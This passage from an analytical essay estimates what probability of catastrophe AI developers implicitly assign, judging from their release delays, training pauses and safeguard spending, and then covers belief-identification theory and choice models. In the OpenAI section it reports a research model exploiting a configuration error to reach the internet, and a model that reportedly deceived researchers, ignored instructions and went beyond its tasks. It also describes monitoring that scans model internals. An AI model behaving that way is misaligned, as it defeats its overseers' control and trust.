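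- If it thinks general release would add a 10% chance of such a wave, the attacks account for $1 billion of the $1.5 billion. Catastrophe has to account for the other $500 million, so the floor falls to 0.1%.
- At 15%, the attacks account for the whole cost, and the floor is zero.

A 15% chance of serious but non-catastrophic harm would therefore be enough to explain the restriction. Anthropic's stated reason fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a fear of catastrophe.

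The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, which Anthropic defines in two ways in the same document. For the RSP, catastrophic risks are the most severe ones, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. For regulatory purposes, they include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A wave of cyberattacks could easily meet the second definition and still fall far short of the first. The restriction is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic took the smaller kind of catastrophe seriously, but poor evidence about the larger kind.

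Even a firm floor would apply only to the risk that general access would have added, because Anthropic's staff and partners were already using the model. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public would not have removed any risk that it would sabotage Anthropic's research or that thieves would steal its weights. Anthropic could therefore have made the same decision however worried it was about either risk.

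The decision to start internal use is more informative about those dangers. Anthropic had noticed early in training that the model would probably be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

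Suppose internal use is worth $10 million a day to the example company, and it expects a one-day review to remove half of the risk from that use. Paying for that day implies a prior risk of at least $10 million/(0.5 × $500 billion), or 0.004%. If the company declined to review for another week, which would have removed a further fifth of the prior risk, then that risk was at most $70 million/(0.2 × $500 billion), or 0.07%. With these figures, the unpublicised decision in February implies a lower ceiling than the famous one in April would have, even if Anthropic had released the model to everybody.

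That ceiling reflects only how the company saw the risk in February. Anthropic later reported that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. It also reported finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. If the example company had known of such problems in February, it might have paid for the extra week. An analyst who copies the April findings into the February entry would wrongly conclude that the company knowingly accepted those dangers.

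The date of the external release is also uncertain. According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum analysis of the company's compliance with its own policy, some partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April. The policy did not define "public deployment", so it is unclear whether this early access counted. For the analyst, giving the first partners access is a separate decision, made before Anthropic had published anything about the model's risks, probably in March.

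Finally, the restriction was only a delay. Anthropic wrote that it was developing the next general-access models and the safeguards they would need. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed, and by November 2026 the public could use an updated version, Fable 5.2. So in April Anthropic gave up some months of general sales rather than the lifetime earnings of a model like Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need their own entries, because a decision to release a later model with new safeguards does not show how safe the earlier one would have been without them.

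### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also postponed its largest planned run, and eWeek reported on 19 August that the company had given no restart date.

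Accounts differ on how freely OpenAI chose to do this. According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slower work on Astra to the framework. But when OpenAI acted, it had not confirmed that the threshold had been reached, only that it could not rule this out, and it said it now needed a broader approach that went beyond the existing framework. It is probably best to split the entry, coding the restrictions on Astra as required by policy and the postponement of the largest run as a freer choice.

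If three months are worth $2 billion to the example company, two weeks are worth about $300 million. If it pauses for two weeks and expects this to remove half of the risk, it acts as if the prior risk is at least 0.3/(0.5 × 500), or about 0.12%. OpenAI's pause cost less than a complete two-week halt would have, because the company continued with smaller training runs and some work on Astra. Halving the cost in the example lowers the minimum to 0.06%.

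The monitoring system may cost more than the pause, because its cost is ongoing. It scans a model's internal activity as the model works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. eWeek described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which would be true only if the whole cluster were running monitored models. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it should count as the company's own spending.

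Suppose the example company spends $5 billion a year on monitored inference. A 20% overhead costs it $1 billion, and if monitoring removes half of the year's risk, the floor is 0.4%, the same as for the $1 billion safeguard. If the company spends only $1 billion on monitored inference, the floor is 0.08%. An analyst cannot turn OpenAI's figure into a probability without knowing how much computing the 20% applies to.

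The September pause is better evidence that what OpenAI learns affects its decisions. EconoTimes reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. Feynman found this kind of response missing among the shuttle's reviewers. But OpenAI was already under heavy public scrutiny, so it might have paused even if it thought catastrophe very unlikely.

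Recording a delay as a cancellation can greatly inflate the floor on a developer's implicit probability of catastrophe. Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra differed on which had happened. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported a delay and quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported a cancellation. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November, so OpenAI gave up at most some weeks of an improved product. If a comparable delay costs the example company $200 million and avoids all of the added risk, the floor is 0.04%. Recording the delay as the loss of a model worth $20 billion would raise the floor to 4%.

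In testing, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Few businesses would pay for an assistant that behaves like that, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone.

### Decisions that governments made

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode. Neither the withdrawal nor the return should contribute to an estimate of Anthropic's beliefs. Anthropic had no lawful alternative to withdrawing the models, so it would have done so whether it thought the added risk was zero or 20%. Its original decision to offer them was voluntary and does imply a ceiling on the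 risk it thought they added. The July return adds little because the same beliefs would explain both releases.

According to Lawfare, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company can refuse such a request, but refusing may be expensive. If the example company expects a refusal to cost it $3 billion in lost contracts and possible sanctions, it will accept a $2 billion delay even if it sees no danger in its model. Its compliance is then evidence of how it expects the government to respond to a refusal. Refusing would have been informative, because the company would have accepted a large penalty in order to release.

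Government influence may also have affected entries for decisions that look like a company's free choice. Both companies had to deal with a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI planned to have government agencies test Astra, and outsiders can't tell whether it could have released the model a week earlier. The safest course is to run the analysis with and without such entries and check whether the result changes.

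### What the public record leaves out

Models that a company shelves quietly are missing from the record. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported on it. In November OpenAI acknowledged holding back what EconoTimes described as "models, including GPT-6.1 Astra", which suggests that there were others. Without a record of a cancellation, an analyst loses a floor on the company's implied probability of catastrophe. If the example company released four models and shelved a fifth because it saw a 3% risk, an analyst who knew only about the releases would find four ceilings of 0.4% and might conclude that the company never saw much danger in its models.

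Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction. A company has good reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible, but little reason to disclose that it considered a pause and decided against it, so the record ends up with too many floors and too few ceilings. Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of omission is more common, so collecting more press reports would not necessarily improve the estimate.

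Internal deployment is even harder to trace. The public knows when Mythos Preview entered internal use because Anthropic chose to publish the date. Anthropic had not previously issued a system card for a model without making that model generally available, so no comparable document exists for any earlier model it kept internal. Under the version of the RSP then in force, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion of certain risky internal models, but the period began only when the company determined that a model qualified. The forum analysis notes that the policy set no deadline for deciding this. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases.

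Other choices are missing from the record because nobody treated them as choices. On most days, developers continue training without anyone asking whether they should slow down. In August 2026, however, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Because Anthropic addressed the question publicly, an analyst can record its decision to continue.

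OpenAI's monitoring before August is a less obvious case. The company concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every model that was using tools, such as software that runs code. An analyst who treats this gap as a decision to save money could calculate a ceiling from the cost of closing it, but the ceiling would be meaningless if nobody at OpenAI had proposed wider monitoring, because there would have been no decision to analyse. An omission should enter the record only when a document shows that somebody with the power to act had considered the alternative, as OpenAI had when its forecasters discussed delaying GPT-4.

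## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Even a complete record of a developer's decisions, including every option and its drawbacks, would not show how likely the developer thought a catastrophe was. A company that releases a model may think a catastrophe is unlikely, or it may think one is likely but give it little weight, and both attitudes can lead to the same decisions.

### Two developers with one record

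The break-even rule compares a company's gain with the added risk multiplied by the loss, so halving the risk and doubling the loss changes no choice. (If the company would also lose the gain in a catastrophe, the odds of catastrophe take the place of its probability, and the same trade-off appears.)

Suppose one developer thinks that releasing its model now would add a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and it values the loss at $1 trillion because it cares about harm to the public as well as to itself. Another developer puts the added risk at 1% but values the loss at only $100 billion because it cares little about anyone outside the company. The expected loss is $1 billion for both. Both would therefore release for a head start worth $2 billion but wait if it were worth only $500 million. Both would pay $400 million for a safeguard that halved the risk, but not $600 million. An analyst could not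 tell the two developers apart from any number of such decisions.

Economists call this an identification problem because several combinations of beliefs and values predict the same choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) credits the economist Charles Manski with drawing attention to how hard it is to infer both preferences and expectations from choices.

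The product of a company's probability of catastrophe and the weight it gives to the harm is enough to predict what the company will do next. But a government that wants the two companies to be more careful needs to know which one is worried. New evidence of danger might change the unworried developer's mind. The worried one already expects danger, so a law that made it pay for harm to others would probably do more than new evidence.

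### Bets on an outcome the bettor cares about

Even bets for fixed sums of money, where everyone can see the stakes, may not reveal what a person believes, because the worth of money or other goods can depend on which outcome occurs. This is called state-dependent utility. The classic example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the result to find out what he thinks of her chances. If money would mean less to him without her, he may prefer bets that pay if she lives, even if he thinks she will probably die.

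Savage avoided this difficulty in his egg example by promising fresh eggs, but nobody can make Mr Smith a similar promise about his wife.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives a version with numbers. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She values extra money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Suppose that each dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, and that somebody offers her a ticket that pays $100 if he recovers. The highest price she will pay, q, is the one at which her expected gain equals her expected loss:

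0.1 × 2 × (100 − q) = 0.9 × 1 × q

This gives 20 = 1.1q, so q is about $18. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will conclude she gives her husband an 18% chance, nearly twice her actual estimate.

The odds implied by the wife's bets are her real odds multiplied by the value of a dollar to her if her husband recovers, relative to its value if he stays paralysed. Her real odds on recovery are 1 to 9. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the implied odds are 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%. In Tsakas's own version, she will pay no more than $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, so she seems to think he has a 90% chance of recovery. She still believes the chance is 10%, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 9 to 1.

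Savage answered Aumann by proposing to treat "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as two different prizes, so that each prize has a fixed worth. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, and told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

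Many theorists have also accepted this problem, on the grounds that the wrong belief and the right one predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. Suppose the husband's employer relies on his wife's opinion and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. The employer would infer 90% from her bets and extend the contract, even though she thinks recovery is very unlikely. A regulator could make the same mistake by treating a developer's implied probability as an expert forecast of the danger.

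Checking whether the bets are consistent does not always expose the error. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation, would become more cautious about money if she died. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event he thinks 10% likely, which can happen only if she lives, than on her death, which he thinks 50% likely. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death, and an analyst who saw this reversal could tell that something was wrong. But if he would instead enjoy every dollar half as much without her, he would bet consistently as if the operation had a two-thirds chance of success, even though he thinks the chance is one half.

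### Extinction

Baccelli also considers a Mr Smith who would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, but he will not pay a cent for a ticket that pays out if she does, so his bets imply a probability of zero. Bets on human extinction have the same problem for everyone. A ticket that pays $1 million after extinction is worthless to its holder, so buyers would offer almost nothing for it however likely they thought extinction was. Baccelli concludes that the only inference from such bets that is always safe is that a person willing to stake something on an event gives it some probability above zero.

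A bet on extinction can work if the person betting on it is paid in advance. Suppose a woman receives $100 today and must repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. If a dollar will be worth as much to her then as now, she should accept only if she thinks extinction is at least 50% likely. But she may expect AI to make her so rich that a dollar in ten years will be worth half as much to her. She would then break even on the same terms even if she thought extinction was impossible, so an analyst can't infer her beliefs from her choice without knowing how she values money.

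A release decision is more informative than a ticket that pays after extinction, because developers would lose their own lives as well as their money, and that prospect can deter them from release. But the strength of that deterrent is part of L, which the analyst already had to assume.

### Tsakas's remedy

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, proposes asking instead about a proxy, which is something connected to the outcome that does not matter to the person once the outcome is settled. In the wife's case, the proxy is her husband's treatment in a drug trial. The method takes five steps.

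1. A coin toss decides whether the husband gets a promising new drug or a placebo. His wife knows that each has a 50% chance, but not which he got.
2. The analyst offers her a bet that he got the placebo, and cancels it unless he recovers. Her choices imply a probability of 12.5%.
3. The analyst offers the same bet again, but cancels this one unless he stays paralysed. Her choices imply 75%.
4. The two answers must average out to the known 50%. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.125r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 40%.
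5. The 40% includes the help he may get from the drug. The chance that he both recovers and got the placebo is 0.4 × 0.125, or 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug.

The bet in step 2 works because she can win or lose money only if her husband recovers. If each dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her possible gain and loss are both multiplied by 81, so the price she will pay stays the same. The same reasoning applies to step 3.

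The method still assumes that the wife does not care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he has recovered. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. It is much more plausible that the wife is indifferent to the contents of a pill than to her husband's health.

Clinical trials are not always available, so Tsakas also suggests using evidence that may be unreliable. For example, the wife might hear that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that half of all such favourable predictions came from experts and half from charlatans who guess at random. The wording matters because, if she heard only that half of the doctors were experts, the chance that a favourable prediction came from an expert would depend on how likely she thought recovery was, which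 is what the analyst is trying to find out.

### What a proxy could be for a developer

A similar proxy for an executive at an AI company might be a warning about one of the company's models. An outside laboratory could tell her that half of its warnings come from careful tests and half from a random generator. The analyst would then offer her two bets that her warning was random, one that counts only if a catastrophe happens within ten years and one that counts only if it does not.

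Suppose she thinks the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the warning is random, and a 4% chance if it is real. She should say the chance that the warning was random is 20% if a catastrophe happens and about 50.8% if it does not. Applying Tsakas's steps to these two answers gives back the 1%. But if she rounds the second answer down to 50%, the method gives zero, and if she says 52%, it gives 2.5%. The wife's recovery was likely enough that small errors did not matter much, but for a rare catastrophe the method needs more precise answers than most people could give.

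The executive may also care about the proxy. If a catastrophe happened, she would probably prefer the warning to have been random, because ignoring a real one would expose her to blame and lawsuits. Tsakas describes a similar difficulty with a student in a mathematics contest. If the student loses, she would rather have lost to well-trained opponents, so their training is a poor proxy for inferring how likely she thought she was to win. The method cannot work at all for extinction, because one of the two bets would pay only if nobody were left to collect.

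Large bets would create another problem, because a developer can influence whether a catastrophe happens. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who is offered $100 if he misses a target. He may accept because he doubts his aim, or because he intends to miss. Similarly, a large enough payment for avoiding a catastrophe could make a developer more careful, which would change the probability the bet was meant to measure.

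A proxy bet must concern a side question with a known chance, and somebody must honour it if a catastrophe happens and cancel it otherwise, or the reverse. No decision in the public record meets these conditions. The results of releasing a model, pausing training or buying a safeguard depend on whether a catastrophe happens, the outcome in which the developer has the greatest stake. Even if executives took proxy bets tomorrow, the bets would reveal their current beliefs, which may differ from what OpenAI's leaders believed when they released GPT-4.

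An earlier paper, Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, offers a less demanding test, which shows only whether a reported probability is too high or too low. Suppose a Democrat has reported how likely her candidate is to win an election, and accuracy earns her a chance at a prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either she wins the prize and the experimenter donates to her candidate's campaign, or neither happens. In the second, she gets either the prize or the donation, but not both. If she chooses the first, she wants the prize more when her candidate is likelier to win, so her reported probability was probably inflated for the same reason as the wife's bets. If she chooses the second, it was too low. For AI, the experimenter would need an action that clearly changes the risk of catastrophe, such as paying for better defences against cyberattacks.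 The result would show whether to treat an executive's reported probability as an upper or a lower bound.

### Goals and errors

So far we have assumed that the chooser acts sensibly given her beliefs and values. Without that assumption, choices reveal even less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because AI researchers hope to teach machines human values by having them observe human behaviour.

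Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains the person's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. They prove that even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

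For example, suppose the example company releases its model to gain a head start worth $2 billion. The company may have put the added risk below 0.4% and chosen sensibly. It may have put the risk at 5% and badly wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but released anyway because nobody dared to move the launch date. It may even have wanted a catastrophe and been incompetent at causing one. Nothing in the record rules out this last explanation. An analyst rejects it as absurd because of what they already know about people and companies.

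Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, does not help choose between explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By that measure, some useless explanations are among the simplest, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do. And if a sensible explanation fits the behaviour, one that reverses both the person's goals and how they pursue them also fits and is about as simple.

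Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much more complicated than the useless ones, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how large this effect was and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that the true explanation is more complicated is a conjecture. They prove their results about simplicity, but the proofs depend on measuring program length in a reasonable computer language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

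People work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree, even though choices alone cannot reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An analyst of AI developers needs such assumptions too, for instance that a company would rather survive than not, and that its leaders understand their own test results. Internal documents can support them. Minutes of a meeting in which managers postponed a launch because of a bad test would weaken the explanation that nobody dared to move the date, assuming the minutes record the real reason.

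### A range for each set of values

Because choices alone cannot determine a developer's values, the analyst should state the assumed values and report the range of probabilities consistent with the choices under each assumption. Econometricians call this kind of result partial identification. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) describes the reverse procedure, which finds every value of an unknown preference that could explain a set of actions under some combination of beliefs and information.

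Suppose again that the example company pays $1 billion to remove half of the risk, then releases its model for a head start worth $2 billion. Waiting would have avoided the remaining risk. The table shows the range for the prior risk under four assumptions about what the company counts as a loss. The last two assume a catastrophe that kills a million people and value each life at $10 million, the figure American agencies use.

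| What the company counts as the loss | L | Implied prior risk |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its own value, because it expects to recover | $50 billion | 4% to 8% |
| Its whole value | $500 billion | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| Its whole value, plus the deaths at a tenth of the official figure | $1.5 trillion | 0.13% to 0.27% |
| Its whole value, plus the deaths at the full official figure | $10.5 trillion | 0.02% to 0.04% |

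The top of the range in each row is only twice the bottom, but the implied probability falls by a factor of about 200 from the first row to the last. Observing more decisions could narrow the range in each row but could not show which row is right. An analyst who reports only "0.4% to 0.8%" has therefore made the most important judgement, how much the company cares about strangers, without telling the reader. With the whole table, readers who disagree with that judgement can find the range that matches their own.

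Hypothetical questions can provide some evidence about values. Baccelli favours an approach by the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which the analyst supplies the probabilities and asks people what they would prefer. An analyst could ask a company's board for the highest risk it would accept in exchange for a $2 billion head start if it knew the risk exactly. If the board's limit was 0.1%, it would be valuing the loss at $2 trillion, whatever it believed about the risk from its actual models. But Baccelli doubts that all such preferences have a clear meaning, because some require people to compare situations in which they would hold conflicting beliefs. A board could also name a strict limit to impress the public.

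Changes in a company's implied probability are easier to infer than its level. In every row of the table, the prior risk multiplied by L is between $2 billion and $4 billion. Suppose that a year later the company pays $4 billion for a safeguard that halves the risk of its next model, then releases that model to gain a head start worth $8 billion. The product is now between $8 billion and $16 billion. If L has not changed, the company's implied probability has risen by a factor of between two and eight, even if the analyst doesn't know L. But L may well have changed. If the company counts only its own value as the loss, and that value has doubled, its implied probability may not have risen.

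## Fitting a model to many decisions, and how that has gone elsewhere

The ranges so far came from one or two decisions each, and the analyst had to supply the gains and losses. When someone rules on thousands of similar cases, a statistician can instead fit a model that predicts the rulings from the facts of each case, then use it to infer the decision-maker's beliefs or values. Researchers have tried this with parole boards, road planners and bail judges. The method works best where refusals are common and someone later learns how the cases turned out, but AI releases meet neither condition.

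### Parole hearings

Falconer and colleagues published a six-step method in *Decision Analysis* in 2024. It requires a harmful event and a preventive decision that an expert makes often. In their main example, the event is a crime by a released prisoner, and the preventive decision is to refuse parole.

1. Collect past decisions, along with the facts of each case. They used the first hearings of 9,580 prisoners before the New York State Parole Board, which refused 6,962 of them.
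2. Choose a model that links the facts to the decision. They used logistic regression, which gives each prisoner a score, S, by adding up weighted facts such as age, sentence and type of crime. The chance of refusal is then 1/(1 + e^(−S)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%.
3. Estimate the weights. Their version is Bayesian, so it starts from a vague prior and produces a range of plausible weights instead of one best set.
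4. Test the model on new cases. They fitted it to 80% of the hearings, predicted the other 1,916, and repeated this with five random splits. It predicted about 79.5% of the decisions correctly.
5. For a given prisoner, draw 100 sets of plausible weights, calculate the chance of refusal under each, and summarise the results with a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1).
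6. Treat that curve as the board's belief about how likely the prisoner is to reoffend.

A model that always predicted refusal would be right 72.7% of the time, so the facts about each prisoner raise accuracy by only about seven percentage points, to 79.5%.

Falconer and colleagues work out the curves for three men. The board granted parole to a 34-year-old convicted of burglary, whose curve has a mean of 0.22. It refused parole to a 23-year-old convicted of possession, whose mean is 0.71, and to a 29-year-old convicted of driving while intoxicated, whose mean is 0.99. If step 6 is right, the board was almost certain that the 29-year-old would offend again.

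The fitted model can also show which facts influence the board. When Falconer and colleagues changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the curve moved noticeably. The board may be prejudiced, or ethnicity may be correlated with something missing from the data, such as the prisoner's social circumstances. The data also omit the case worker's report that the board reads on each prisoner.

### Why a refusal rate is not a risk

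The first five steps are ordinary statistics, but step 6 depends on a conjecture. Falconer and colleagues reason that a board must think reoffending likely if it refuses parole and unlikely if it grants it. They conclude that the probability of a refusal approximates the probability that the board assigns to reoffending.

Suppose a parole board refuses release whenever it puts the risk of reoffending above 5%, and it puts that risk at 6% for every prisoner. It refuses everyone. The model therefore learns to predict refusal with near certainty, and step 6 turns this into a belief that nearly every prisoner will reoffend. If the board then lowers its estimate to 4%, it releases everyone, and the inferred risk drops by almost a hundred percentage points even though the board's own estimate fell by only two.

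A refusal rate between these extremes mostly reflects information that the analyst cannot see. Imagine 100 prisoners who look exactly like the 23-year-old in the data. After reading the case workers' reports, the board estimates a 6% risk for 71 of them and a 4% risk for the other 29. It refuses the 71, so the method gives a risk of 71%, although the board's average estimate is 5.4%.

The conjecture would hold if a board drew lots, refusing six of every hundred prisoners it thought 6% likely to reoffend. It would also hold if different panels heard the cases and their thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither plausibly describes how people decide about serious harms, for which the usual threshold is far below 50%.

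The width of the curve is also a misleading measure of how sure the board was. The drunk driver's curve is very narrow, with nearly all of it above 0.985, because thousands of hearings let the statistician estimate the weights precisely. Ten times as many hearings would make it narrower still, even if the board were no surer about him.

The fitted model can still rank kinds of prisoner by how dangerous the board thinks they are. If the board applies one threshold to everybody, and the case workers' reports vary about as much for one kind of prisoner as for another, then a higher refusal rate means that the board thinks those prisoners more dangerous. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires the threshold, and to find it the analyst must again estimate gains and losses. Falconer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how accurate the inferred beliefs are, and suggest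 adjusting those beliefs using cases whose outcomes are known.

For an AI developer, the event would be a catastrophe and the preventive decision would be to withhold a model. The example company, with a break-even probability of 0.4%, would release every model if it put the added risk of each at 0.3%. But for any company that releases every model, the method gives an estimate of perceived risk that is essentially zero.

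Withholding a few models produces an error in the other direction. If the company withholds two models out of 40, the average fitted chance of withholding is 5%, so the company's inferred probability of catastrophe is also 5% per release. But a company that believed this and had a break-even probability of 0.4% would have released none of the 40.

### How many decisions it takes

A better model has a threshold built in. Laidlaw and Russell, who infer the threshold of somebody whose probabilities are already known, prove how many decisions an observer needs. Suppose the cases arrive independently and the decision-maker acts whenever the probability reaches c. The observer can then find c to within ε, with a chance of error no greater than δ, after m decisions, where

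m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Here p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold c. At least a share s = p_c × ε of the cases must fall in a narrow band just above c, and at least the same share must fall in an equally narrow band just below it.

The threshold must lie between the highest probability at which the person held back and the lowest at which she acted, so the observer needs at least one case in each band. The chance that m independent cases all miss a given band is at most (1 − s)^m, which is less than e^(−sm). The chance of missing at least one of the two bands is therefore at most 2e^(−sm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

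For 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. If a tenth of all cases fall in each band, 37 decisions are enough. If one in a hundred does, the observer needs 369. The total number of cases matters only because a larger collection is more likely to include close calls. Clear-cut cases, like the traveller with the perfectly accurate negative test, add nothing. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that any method needs more decisions as close calls become rarer.

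Those numbers assume an ideal decision-maker. A hurried emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer may not know which measurements she ignores. Laidlaw and Russell show that under certain conditions the observer can still find the threshold, but halving the error then takes roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the observer knows only that the doctor's choices are nearly as good as the best ones, even an unlimited number of decisions may not reveal the threshold.

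The analyst knows, at least roughly, the break-even probability of each decision and wants to estimate the developer's own probability of catastrophe. Suppose the example company thinks that every release adds the same risk. Its decisions then switch from waiting to releasing once the break-even probability exceeds its estimate of that risk.

Suppose the break-even probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 4%, because the delays would have cost anything from nothing to $20 billion. If the analyst wants to locate the company's belief to within 0.1 percentage points, each band would contain 2.5% of the decisions, and the analyst would need about 148 decisions. With 40 decisions, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only about 0.37 points, which is nearly as large as the 0.4% the analyst is trying to measure. Even this is optimistic, because the company's view of the risk will change from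 model to model, and outsiders know the break-even probabilities only to within a factor of several.

### A record with almost no refusals

The example also assumed a good mix of releases and refusals, but real developers release nearly everything they finish. A complete list of one company's decisions might have a few dozen entries, almost all of them releases. Restraint makes up a far larger share of the decisions that made the news, like the twelve coded earlier.

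Suppose the example company has made 40 decisions and released every time. If it had a fixed chance, p, of withholding a model, the probability of this record would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is highest when p is zero. Logistic regression can produce a probability close to zero but never exactly zero. A score of −4 means a 1.8% chance of withholding and a score of −10 means 0.005%, and a lower score always fits the record slightly better. The fitted score therefore falls without limit, until the software stops at an arbitrary large negative number or gives an error message.

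A Bayesian prior prevents this, but it then largely determines the answer. After 40 releases, an analyst who started by treating all values of p as equally likely will estimate a 2.4% chance that the company withholds the next model. An analyst who started with a prior worth 100 imaginary decisions, one of them a refusal, will estimate 0.7% from the same releases.

The analyst can still calculate an upper bound on p, the rate at which the company withholds models like these. If p were 7.2%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 40 releases in a row, so any larger value is hard to reconcile with the record. To infer anything about catastrophe from this bound, the analyst also needs the gains and losses.

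The 7.2% upper bound is valid only if the 40 releases were separate judgements, and a company's releases are not separate. Several may be versions of one model, follow from one policy, or come from the same executives within a few months. If the 40 releases reflect only ten separate judgements, the upper bound rises to 26%.

One or two refusals help less than an analyst might expect. Suppose the company withheld two of the 40 models, and these were the only two that took unauthorised actions in tests. Unauthorised actions then predict refusal perfectly, so the weight on them grows without limit, as the score did before. The same two models may also have been the company's largest, or the only ones it finished after an embarrassing security breach. Each explanation would fit the two refusals equally well, and the analyst cannot use the 38 releases of smaller, better-behaved models to choose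 between them.

The threshold approach gives a more usable result. If the added risk is the same every time, 40 releases imply that the company estimates it to be no higher than the lowest of the 40 break-even probabilities. The most informative release is the one with the least to gain. If the company hurried out a minor upgrade for a head start worth only $200 million, the upper limit for that release is 0.04%. But a minor upgrade probably adds less danger than a new model, so this limit applies only to the upgrade. If the risk can differ between models, the analyst has a separate upper limit for each release and no lower limit for any of them.

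### Where to put a road

Economists have used this kind of model for half a century to infer what public agencies value. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, a Berkeley graduate student brought the economist Daniel McFadden thesis data in 1965 on where California's highway department chose to put its freeways. McFadden worked out a method by 1968. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* set out the theory in 1975, and McFadden (1976) reported the evidence in a second paper with the same main title.

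McFadden looked for a rule that would explain the department's choices, without claiming that officials consciously followed one. He examined how the department weighed benefits against costs, what value it implicitly put on indirect effects, and whether politics influenced the routes it chose.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of such methods, explains the reasoning behind them. Each option has a value, V, that depends on its measured features, plus a random part for everything the analyst cannot measure. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the probability of choosing option j is

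P_j = e^(V_j) / (e^(V_1) + e^(V_2) + … ),

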